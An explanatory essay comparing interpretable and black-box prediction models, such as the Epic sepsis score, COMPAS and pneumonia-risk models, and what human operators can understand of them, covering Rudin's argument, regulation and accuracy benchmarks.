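# Interpretable and black-box models for human decision-makers: what operators can understand in limited time

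## What makes a model interpretable or a black box?

Many officials, clinicians and other professionals now use a computer's prediction when they make decisions. The prediction comes from a model, which is a formula or procedure, usually fitted to past cases. The model turns facts about a new case, called features, into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A model is interpretable if its own calculation is simple enough for a person to read and follow. It is a black box if people cannot do this, either because the calculation is too complicated or because the model's owner keeps it secret. The operator is the person who receives the output and must act on it, question it or override it.

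A nurse on an American hospital ward opens a patient's record and sees the number 31. This is a score from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, and it indicates the patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the software recalculates it every 15 minutes for every patient, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. An alert appears when the score exceeds a threshold that each hospital system chooses. A higher score means a higher risk, but 31 does not mean a 31% chance, as Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the current version of the model on records from three Boston-area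 hospitals and found that, at a threshold of 25, it wrongly flagged about six hospital stays for every one it flagged correctly.

The nurse has reason to ask which facts pushed this 31 up, whether a corrected lab result would bring it back under the threshold, whether it reflects this morning's surgery, and whether it is simply wrong. Other patients are waiting. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists the bedside among the places where a person must understand an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist in a laboratory may have days. The kind of model that produced the number partly determines how many of these questions the nurse can answer.

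### From weighted sums to deep networks

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a fixed starting number, and turns the sum into a probability. With features x₁ to xₙ and weights b₁ to bₙ, the formula is

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)).

The outer part of the formula only converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A larger sum always gives a higher probability, so the sign of a weight shows whether increasing its feature raises or lowers the probability. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models this way and gives interpretability as a reason, as Lipton (2018) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

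A points score is a logistic regression pared down until a person can do it in their head. It adds a few small whole numbers, one for each feature present, and the reader looks up the total in a table of risks. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It has five lines. Two or more prior arrests add a point, and so does an age of 18 to 24 at release; an age of 40 or over takes a point away; the other two lines concern the arrest record. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and nothing on those other lines scores 2, and the table gives a risk of 73.1%. (The table is just the logistic formula applied to the total minus one.)

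An additive model gives each feature a curve instead of the single weight used in logistic regression, and adds up the heights of the curves. An example comes from COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct its general score from public records and concluded that each extra year of age probably lowers the raw score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from there to 50, and by 0.021 after that. This curve is simple enough to sketch by hand. Additive models can follow bends in the data that a straight line misses, and they keep much of a linear model's readability because, as *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains, they leave out interactions, which are effects that one feature has only in combination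 with another.

Decision trees and rule lists use tests instead of addition. Each fork in a decision tree is a yes-or-no question about one feature, and the branch where a case ends up gives the prediction. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that every path through a tree amounts to an if-then rule. A rule list is a set of such rules in a fixed order, and the first one that fits the case determines the prediction. Rudin gives a complete rule list that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest. Otherwise, if there are more than three priors, predict arrest. For everyone else, predict no arrest.

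A random forest grows many decision trees, each on a different random sample of the past cases, and takes their average or majority vote. Boosting, the method behind the current Epic score, builds trees one after another and fits each to the errors that the earlier trees left. Anyone can read one tree, but reading hundreds and combining their answers is much harder, and the current Epic model uses 66 features.

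A deep network passes the features through many layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, applies a simple adjustment (such as replacing negative results with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. Each step is basic arithmetic, but a network has thousands to billions of weights, and the numbers in its middle layers rarely correspond to anything a clinician or judge could name.

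### Too complicated, or secret

Random forests and deep networks are black boxes because of their size, but COMPAS differs because its maker, Northpointe, published the form of the calculation without the weights. The violence score is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest, and subscales for history of violence, history of noncompliance, and education and work, with each weight given only as the letter "w". Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from models that are proprietary, and puts COMPAS only in the proprietary group, so it would apparently count as interpretable if the weights were published. Rudin, Wang and Coker call COMPAS complicated as well, because 137 questionnaire items feed into it. Both descriptions seem fair, since the final sum has few terms but depends on a long questionnaire.

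The first version of the Epic score was also a black box because it was secret. Wong and colleagues describe it as a proprietary logistic regression, so a nurse using it sees the output of a weighted sum but not the weights. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025.

Publishing a model would end its secrecy but not reduce its complexity, so it matters which of the two an operator faces. Outsiders know which features a complicated but open model uses and can run test cases through it, which they may not be able to do with a simple but secret one. Northpointe's documentation describes a score that falls in a straight line with age, but the Broward County scores did not fit a straight line, which led Rudin and colleagues to their three-part curve. They could not confirm the curve because only the company can check it.

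Whether a model is opaque also depends on who is looking at it. Ordish and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, a report for the Wellcome Trust, stress that one observer may understand a model fully while another, with the same information, cannot understand it at all. For example, a published logistic regression is little help to someone who doesn't know what a regression weight is.

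### What it takes to follow a model

Lipton distinguishes three meanings of "transparent". The strictest is simulatability, which means that a person can take the model's features and weights and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each part of the model have its own meaning, such as a split in a decision tree labeled "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method. Training a linear model provably converges to a single solution, but no such guarantee existed for deep networks when Lipton wrote. This kind of guarantee is useful to people who build and retrain models, but of little use to a nurse trying to interpret a patient's score.

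Simulatability is the sense of interpretability closest to an operator's needs, but Lipton warns that no model type has it automatically. What counts as a "reasonable" time to work through a model is a matter of opinion, though human minds are limited enough that there isn't much room for disagreement. A linear model with a great many features, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can all fail, and may be less transparent than a compact neural network, so the model type is at best a rough guide. A very large tree can still have a short path for the case at hand, and an operator might follow that path easily without understanding the rest of the tree. Guidotti and colleagues call understanding a single decision local interpretability and understanding the whole model global interpretability. Local interpretability may be enough for an operator who has two minutes to decide about one patient.

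A decomposable model can also mislead, even when each part has a plain meaning, because the weight on a feature depends on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's flu example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Ordish and Hall take another example, about house prices, from Molnar. A model that already includes floor area can give the number of rooms a negative weight, because among houses of equal size the one with more rooms has smaller rooms. An operator who reads only that weight may wrongly conclude that adding rooms makes a house cheaper.

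When a model is not simulatable, its makers often add an explanation of its output, which a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin describes the usual form as a second model built to imitate most of the black box's behaviour, which might yield a statement such as "people behind on their current credit are more likely to default". An operator using an interpretable model reads the calculation itself, whereas an added explanation may match the black box's answers while using different features to reach them. Much of Rudin's case for interpretable models rests on this difference between the explanation and the model's own calculation.

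### Three tests of understanding

Whether people really follow a model is something researchers can measure, and they have mostly used three tasks.

In forward simulation, a person sees a case and predicts the model's output for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who set out the task in 2017, count a prediction as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check that a client's risk score was calculated correctly.

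The same lawyer may want to argue that a small correction to the client's record would have changed the score. This is a what-if task, which has two versions. Slack and colleagues altered one feature and asked participants for the new output. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked participants to pick one feature and change it as little as possible to flip the model's answer. The second version takes more work because the person has to find the change as well as work out its effect.

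The remaining task is to notice when an output is wrong for the case at hand. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people a linear model's price predictions for New York apartments and asked for their own estimates. They included some unusual apartments, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, that the model priced far too high. The researchers measured how much each person's estimate differed from the model's. Staying close to the model's prediction on the unusual apartments is overreliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong.

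A person can have one of these abilities without the others. Forward simulation compares a person's guess with the model's output. Noticing an error means suspecting that the output differs from the true outcome before that outcome is known. Someone who has fully mastered the model's arithmetic will reproduce its mistakes, and needs some knowledge from outside the model to recognize them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats forward simulation as a measure of one ability among several, and separates it from studies of whether people rely on an output or decide well with it. Deciding well also takes more than noticing errors, because a nurse who spots a false alert must still choose what to do. A nurse who understands nothing about the model may still do well by following it, if the model is good.

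### Weighing an output against what the model lacks

Besides exposing errors, outside knowledge lets an operator contextualise an output, which means weighing it against information the model lacks. The term comes from *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST, which also uses it for relating the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. Broniatowski uses "explanation" and "interpretation" differently from Rudin. In the report, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, and an interpretation is what the output means to the person deciding. When a car's check-engine light comes on, the explanation is an irregularity in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

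Broniatowski's medical example shows an operator doing this. A logistic regression estimates a 5–10% chance that a patient's throat infection is bacterial, and the system recommends no antibiotics. The physician knows that this patient is unusually prone to bacterial infection and prescribes antibiotics anyway. The model may have calculated the probability correctly from its inputs.

To adjust a model's score well, an operator has to know which facts the model used. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but many may not know it is missing. Operators can also count a fact twice, as when a nurse raises a patient's score for a fever that the score already includes. A list of the model's features would prevent both errors, even for a deep network, but it would not show how much to adjust the score. A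 readable model helps with this by showing how much other facts count. On Rudin's points score, a parole officer can see that two prior arrests are worth one point, and can ask whether the missing fact should count for more or less.

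## Why do some researchers reject black boxes for high-stakes decisions?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against using black boxes for decisions that can deprive people of their liberty or harm their health. One of her several reasons is that a score nobody can interpret is hard to adjust. In her paper, whose full version dates from 2019, she criticises organisations that deploy a black box and then add an explanation for the people who have to work with it. She wants them to try an interpretable model first.

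### Rudin's argument

These researchers argue that if a simple model gave the same output as a black box in every case, it could replace the black box. So if an organisation needs its black box, any simpler explanation must differ from it in some cases. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

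The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. Doctors use tests that are sometimes wrong, and an explanation that is usually right could still help. But an operator can't tell from the screen whether the present case is among the 90% where the explanation is right or the 10% where it is wrong.

An explanation can match a black box's outputs almost perfectly and still use different features. In American arrest data, age and criminal history both correlate with race, so a rule that uses race can reproduce many of the outputs of a model that doesn't. Rudin thinks this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. If COMPAS ignores race, as she suspects, an explanation that uses race would predict the scores quite well but misinform a judge about how they were calculated.

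This part of the argument doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would have reversed the output, for example that an applicant with $1,000 less debt would have got the loan. Software can find such a change by running the black box itself, so the statement can be exactly true. Rudin objects to them on practical grounds, because several different changes would usually reverse the output. One applicant may find it easier to pay off $5,000 of debt, while another may find it easier to get a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender rarely knows which is easier for a given applicant, so it can't tell which change to suggest.

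Another premise is that people cannot properly combine an opaque score with facts the model leaves out. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, imagine a judge who knows that a defendant has joined a drug treatment programme, which the database does not record. With an opaque score, they argue, the judge cannot weigh the programme on the same scale as age and past crimes. The judge must either ignore the score and rely on their own unexplained judgement, or follow it with little or no adjustment, in which case an officially advisory score determines the decision. This slightly overstates the problem, since a judge who knows which features the model uses, and how often people with that score are rearrested, can still adjust the estimate roughly, though the size of the adjustment would be a guess.

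Rudin also argues that complicated inputs lead to unnoticed errors. The COMPAS questionnaire has more than 130 items. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a rule list with three features, the chance is about 3%.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, which now trades as equivant, disputes the count. Its 2018 statement, *Official Response to Science Advances*, says that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the questionnaire measures a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the violence score draws on at most 26 items. The figures may be compatible if the company counts each subscale as one input. With 26 items, the chance that a form contains an error falls to about 23%. That would still affect many forms, though the errors may be too small to matter.

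A simple model can still lead to mistakes. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian defendant whose criminal history somebody mistyped into a very simple scoring system. The court released him, and he killed a bystander before his trial. But with a simple model, there are fewer places to look for an error, and people can see its effect. In the Broward County records, the same researchers found a man with a COMPAS score of 1, the lowest possible, despite convictions or charges that included cocaine trafficking and felony battery. They suspected a data error but could not confirm it without the formula.

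The case for interpretable models depends on how well they predict. Rudin argues that with tabular data and meaningful features, such as ages and lab values, they often predict about as well as black boxes. She also reports that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Her explanation is that many different models may fit a limited set of past cases almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This gives analysts a reason to search for one but doesn't guarantee that they will find it.

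Rudin adds that interpreting a model can help make it more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and reprocessing it.

### The proposed rule

Rudin derives a possible legal mandate from these premises, under which nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold one anyway could face a charge of false advertising. She suggests that public bodies or foundations could pay the developers of an interpretable model a lump sum and release the model to everyone. She concedes that a mandate applied too broadly might drive companies out of fields where their models would do good.

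Rudin's rule is milder than the title of her paper, since it allows any black box that predicts better than interpretable models. Its weakness is that it bars a black box only when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A seller can truthfully report that none is available when nobody has tried to build one, and Rudin says that building one can take significant computation and expert knowledge of the field. Her second proposal handles this better, because it would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable models perform on the same task. The organisation would then have to try building one, and a hospital or court could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the opacity.

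Both proposals compare the accuracy of models on their own. Neither requires a test of whether operators make better decisions with the interpretable one.

### Glenn Rodríguez's parole

In 2016 the New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) attributes the refusal to a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found an error in one of the inputs only after the decision, and he could not get anyone to correct it. He would have had to show that the error affected the score, which required the weights, and the company that makes COMPAS treats those as a trade secret. He went back to the board in 2017 with the same faulty score, argued for parole in spite of it, and won his release in May.

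Rodríguez had seen his own inputs, so Rudin and colleagues take the case as proof that people need to see how they are scored as well as their data. This seems right, but the case supports disclosure more strongly than it supports interpretable models. Rodríguez needed to know how correcting one answer would change his score. Anyone with access to the software could have found out by entering the corrected answer, and that would have worked just as well if COMPAS had been a deep network. A published weighted sum would have let him calculate the new score himself, by hand, which is a real advantage for a prisoner, though a smaller one than the case first suggests.

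In its defence, the company says every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring. If so, the parole board could have checked the error itself. Rudin and colleagues reply that "the agency" does not include the person being scored, and they doubt that judges know much more than that person does. In 2016, ruling on a challenge by a defendant named Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use COMPAS in sentencing, partly because the score was only advisory. The court required each pre-sentence report to include a written warning that the company had kept secret how it weighs the factors, which leaves the judge in much the same position as the defendant.

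Rudin and colleagues report that by 2020 the company was trying to publish its model under a patent. In an op-ed, the law professor Martha Rayner criticised the New York board for relying on a version called COMPAS Re-entry without letting outsiders examine it (Fordham Law News, *Times Union*, 2023).

### The pneumonia model

The medical case dates from the mid-1990s, when an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, told the story in 2015. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient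 who survived.)

Another team member was training a rule-based model on the same data, and it produced the surprising rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers took this to the doctors at their next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the patients tended to seek help early. They survived more often because of the treatment, and sending them home because a model rated them low-risk would have denied them that treatment.

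The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and the team could fix it by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive value. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned it too, and they knew several ways to repair the network for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get more aggressive care and therefore appear to be at lower risk than they were. The team went ahead with the logistic regression, although it was less accurate.

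Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model included a few terms for pairs of features, which a reader can view as heat maps. It matched or beat the other methods they tried, and its graphs immediately showed the asthma effect. The earlier worry about unknown problems was reasonable, because the graphs also showed that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease apparently lowered the risk, which the rule-based model had never revealed.

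Each feature has its own graph, so a person can redraw one without changing the others. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates this with an editing tool. One edit sets the predicted risk for asthmatic patients to average, a cautious change because a doctor might argue that it should be above average. Another smooths the graph for age, where the predicted chance of death jumped by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87.

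Whether such a pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana notes that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want the asthma effect in the model, because asthma patients do survive more often under current treatment. The effect becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets that treatment. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, since those patients received the same care.

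The case has limits as evidence. Nobody reported testing the neural network for the asthma pattern, although the team could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and compared the outputs. A black box allows that check, but somebody has to think of running it, and although 46 features are manageable, they form 1,035 pairs. The case also doesn't show that operators would notice such a problem, because the people who caught it were researchers and doctors on a development project, with days to think about one odd rule. A doctor in an emergency department who sees a low risk score for an asthmatic patient has less time to question it, even if the graphs are one click away.

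### When readable weights mislead

Critics of Rudin's position reply that a person can read a linear model correctly and still form a false belief. As in the flu and house-price examples, a weight can change sign when the model gains or loses a related feature. Similarly, retraining the pneumonia model with one new feature highly correlated with asthma would probably make asthma raise the predicted risk again, according to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018).

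Suppose that almost every patient with asthma also has an inhaler, and almost nobody else does. A model could give asthma a weight of 1 and the inhaler a weight of 0. It could also use 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. Each version adds 1 for a patient with both, so the predictions are nearly identical and the data provide little basis for choosing between them. But a doctor who sees the weight of −2 may conclude that inhalers protect against the disease the model predicts.

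Rudin accepts that many models with different weights can predict equally well, but concludes that a domain expert can therefore choose the one that makes most sense without losing accuracy. She also warns that the weights in a purely predictive model do not describe causes. Her reply works well for the people who build the model, but an operator receives only the finished version, with no sign that the designers could have chosen other weights. How much this matters depends on the task. The weights of 3 and −2 are exactly right for forward simulation and for working out how a corrected entry would change the score. They mislead an operator who treats them as facts about medicine, for instance when deciding whether the model has made a mistake.

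Heavy processing of the data causes a related problem. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that even a simple sum lacks meaningful parts if its features are highly engineered or anonymous. COMPAS has this problem on a small scale. Its subscale for education and work combines 12 questionnaire items, so a judge who knew the subscale's weight would still need to know how the 12 items produce the subscale score.

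### A better black box or a weaker readable model?

In the pneumonia project, the readable model, a logistic regression, was less accurate than the neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the neural network would have rated the one who died as higher risk 86 times in 100, and the logistic regression 77 times. Some of the difference comes from very sick patients whom the logistic regression would have rated as safer than others who recovered. Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help, and one could treat a black box the same way. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that if trust just means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy whether or not it is interpretable.

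Researchers who reject black boxes usually reply that the network's accuracy score of 0.86 came from the wrong test. The score described patients who had already received the hospital's normal care, and the project planned to change that care. A drug trial avoids this problem because the researchers give the drug and observe what happens. A comparable trial of the network would have provided strong evidence, but it might have exposed asthmatic patients to the harm that the doctors feared. Reading an interpretable model before using it puts no patients at risk. Trials and reading the model also catch different faults, so a hospital has good reason to do both.

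Rudin's rule applies only when the two models perform equally well, so it does not settle every case. Sometimes a better interpretable model removes the need to choose, as the additive model later did for pneumonia, but in other cases the performance gap stays large. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) compared a neural network with a transparent linear model, using the same features to predict visits for children's asthma attacks in coastal Virginia. The linear model's R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for, was 58% lower, and its average error was 44% higher. A health service that had to choose between those two models today would struggle to justify the linear one. The researchers used the network as a benchmark whose behaviour could guide the design of simpler models, a use of black boxes that Rudin also endorses.

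Rudin and colleagues accept that judges who decide without data are also black boxes, and probably more biased and less consistent than a statistical score. A well-tested opaque score might therefore still improve on unaided judgement. They would answer that a transparent score could do the same. For predicting rearrest they have good grounds, since the rule list built from Broward County data had similar error rates to COMPAS.

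### Trade secrets and gaming

Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can protect a company's investment in a model. COMPAS grew out of years of theoretical and empirical research, and a firm might never pay for such work if it could not protect it. They reply that academics have been willing to build criminal justice models at no cost to the courts, and that these models predict equally well. This reply is persuasive for rearrest, where researchers have public records, but less so for products that depend on private data and constant maintenance, as many hospital systems do.

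Rudin observes that a company that wants to keep its model secret also has a reason to make it complicated, because outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a model with very few features. As a compromise between full publication and full secrecy, the New York Times article recommends the protective orders that American courts already use in civil cases. Under these orders, a company shows its secrets to the other side's lawyers, who may not pass them on. A defendant's lawyer could then test the formula, and competitors would not see it.

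Another argument for secrecy is that people who know how a score works will manipulate it. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that anyone who raises their credit score has also become a better borrower. Actual credit scores don't fully meet this standard. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes how borrowers can lower their debt ratio by requesting a higher credit limit while spending the same amount, and adds that such tactics may make the score less predictive. FICO and Experian both acknowledge that people can do this, and publish guides to improving one's rating. Manipulation is therefore a stronger argument for secrecy when a score uses features people can change quickly, such as credit limits, than when it uses features they cannot change, such as age or past arrests. COMPAS relies partly on defendants' answers to a questionnaire, which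 they can shade.

### How far regulators agree

European authorities share much of Rudin's concern but do not go as far as her rule. The closest to her position is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) discusses decisions such as credit scoring and the evaluation of job performance, where a human reviewer often has no natural way to judge an output independently. For these decisions, the EDPS sees "clear advantages" in models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees and rule-based systems. It recommends adding explanations to systems that are too complex to interpret directly, but warns that explanations cannot fully replace the benefits of an interpretable model.

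The same paper describes the belief that transparency and explanations improve oversight as a flawed assumption. An explanation of how a system normally works may not help a reviewer notice an unusual case that the system handles badly, and it may make the reviewer overconfident. The EDPS's warning is about added explanations, but it could also apply to a readable model. The paper does not interpret the law, so it creates no duty to choose one model over another.

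Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to overreliance, and disregard or override the system. Neither article prescribes a type of model, so a provider could try to comply with a deep network and good interpretation tools. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both enough understanding to recognise when to step in and the power to do so. A readable formula provides only part of that understanding, and it doesn't give the overseer the power to intervene.

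These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review reported the change in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that EU data protection law gave an Austrian customer the right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in an automated credit check (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused the customer a contract worth about €10 a month after the check, which Dun & Bradstreet Austria carried out. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the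 information is a trade secret, it must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

The judgment concerns the customer's rights and does not settle what a bank clerk or a judge should see on the screen. It also differs from Rudin's position in an important way, because a company can describe the effect of a changed input without replacing its black box. Such a right would have helped Rodríguez, who could have asked what his score would be with the one wrong answer corrected.

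## How much accuracy does an interpretable model cost?

Rudin's rule would bar a black box only when an interpretable model predicts equally well, and how often that happens depends mostly on the data. On tables of meaningful features, such as ages and lab values, an interpretable model is usually only slightly less accurate than a black box, but occasionally it is much less accurate. On images, sound and text, it usually loses too much accuracy to be useful. A new kind of neural network has recently raised the accuracy that interpretable models have to match on tables.

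### Why the cost depends on the data

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why simple models sometimes lose no accuracy. The Rashomon set contains every model in a given family whose error is at most L* + ε, where L* is the lowest error that any model in the family reaches and ε is a small chosen tolerance.

Rudin and her colleagues expect the set to be large, and so likely to contain a simple model, when the outcome is noisy, meaning that much of it can't be predicted from the features. Suppose that prison records can at best sort released prisoners into a group with a 30% risk of rearrest and a group with a 70% risk. A model that sorts them perfectly will predict rearrest correctly 70% of the time, and no model using those records can expect to do better. A cruder model that puts one person in 20 in the wrong group will still be correct 68% of the time. Any extra patterns that a more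 flexible model fits in the past cases are coincidences. Testing also can't easily separate the leading models. With 1,000 test cases, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The argument is much weaker when the features almost determine the outcome. A photograph usually leaves no doubt about whether it shows a dog, so a model could in principle be right nearly every time, and a simple model's mistakes can't be attributed to noise. The individual features are also harder to use. A pixel means nothing by itself, because it may fall on the dog in one picture and on the grass in the next, yet a weighted sum has to give it the same weight in both. A deep network can combine pixels into edges and shapes over many layers. Words cause a similar problem, since "infection" should not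 raise a patient's predicted risk when the note reads "no sign of infection".

*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article for managers from the business school INSEAD, reports that analysts at Morgan Stanley found simple trading rules worked well on very noisy financial data. But a black box may be the only feasible option for diagnosis from medical images, according to the article.

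In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz argue that once developers have specified where and why they will use a model, they can sometimes resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability without moral judgement, because either some model offers both or one choice is clearly better for the purpose. This seems right for the cases of the prisoners and the photographs. It is less convincing for a hospital whose interpretable model misses a few more patients than its black box, because somebody still has to weigh the harm to those patients against the benefits of a readable score.

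### Comparisons across many tables

Researchers at INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared interpretable and black-box models on nearly 100 datasets. According to INSEAD Knowledge, an interpretable model could replace the black box on almost 70% of them without losing accuracy.

The researchers' journal paper reports nearly the reverse of what the article says. On 90 tables with yes-or-no outcomes, the best black box beat the best interpretable model in 68.89% of cases. The article may have reversed the figure, or it may have counted very small losses as no loss. The paper does support the weaker claim that the difference was small on most tables, though the black box was far ahead on a few and the interpretable model on a few others.

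The researchers set a strict standard for interpretability. They allowed a decision tree at most seven end points, a rule set seven rules and a logistic regression seven weights, and they did not try additive models. They also left out boosted trees, so the black boxes were not the strongest available. The black boxes' advantage tended to grow when no straight boundary could separate the two outcomes and to shrink when more of the data was irrelevant noise, which fits the Rashomon argument.

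Training the small models on the black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes narrowed the gap slightly. *When stakes are high* (2020) describes a more elaborate version of this method, which turns boosted trees into a readable formula that replaces the trees instead of explaining them. Across six datasets, the formula's error was on average 0.64% higher than the trees', and on four the increase was below 0.5%. The error measure was Poisson deviance, which scores predictions of counts. When counts are very noisy, most of the deviance is error that no model could remove, so a small percentage increase in deviance can be a larger percentage of the error that a model could remove.

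In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025), another interpretable method, FastSRS, reached test accuracy comparable to that of random forests and boosted trees. The paper's datasets include credit records.

An organisation that wants an interpretable model still has to choose a type. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real tables. On the 137 tables where the task was to predict an amount, additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, consistently performed best. On the 79 tables with yes-or-no outcomes, no method led consistently, and the characteristics of a table did not reliably predict which method would do best on it. Many officials and clinicians face yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will default, so their analysts need to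 try several types. Methods that search for the smallest possible model also took much longer to train, which affects the analyst but not the operator.

### Pretrained networks for tables

For about a decade, boosted trees were the usual choice when accuracy on tabular data mattered most. Pretrained networks such as the TabPFN family now compete with them. The second version of TabPFN was trained on about 100 million artificial tables. An analyst gives it an organisation's past cases and the new case, and it returns a prediction in a single pass without further training. Because the network works from the past cases afresh each time, there is no formula for predicting sepsis or loan default that anyone could print out.

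*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that ranks these networks alongside older methods. The team examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. Team member Frank Hutter is also affiliated with Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, but the code and results are public. The benchmark rates models with the Elo system used in chess. A model rated d points above another is expected to beat it on a share of tables equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

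Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the ratings as of 10 June 2026. The last column below gives the result of applying the formula to them. The additive model is an explainable boosting machine, which uses boosting to build its curves.

| Model | Type | Rating | Expected wins against the additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | pretrained network | 1673 | 91% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1433 | 72% |
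| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1417 | 70% |
| Explainable boosting machine | additive model | 1272 | – |
| Random forest | many trees, averaged | 1171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression | weighted sum | 962 | 14% |

The additive model ranks above the random forest, so some interpretable models beat some black boxes. Logistic regression ranks far lower and should lose to TabPFN-3 on about 98% of tables. The list does not include individual decision trees.

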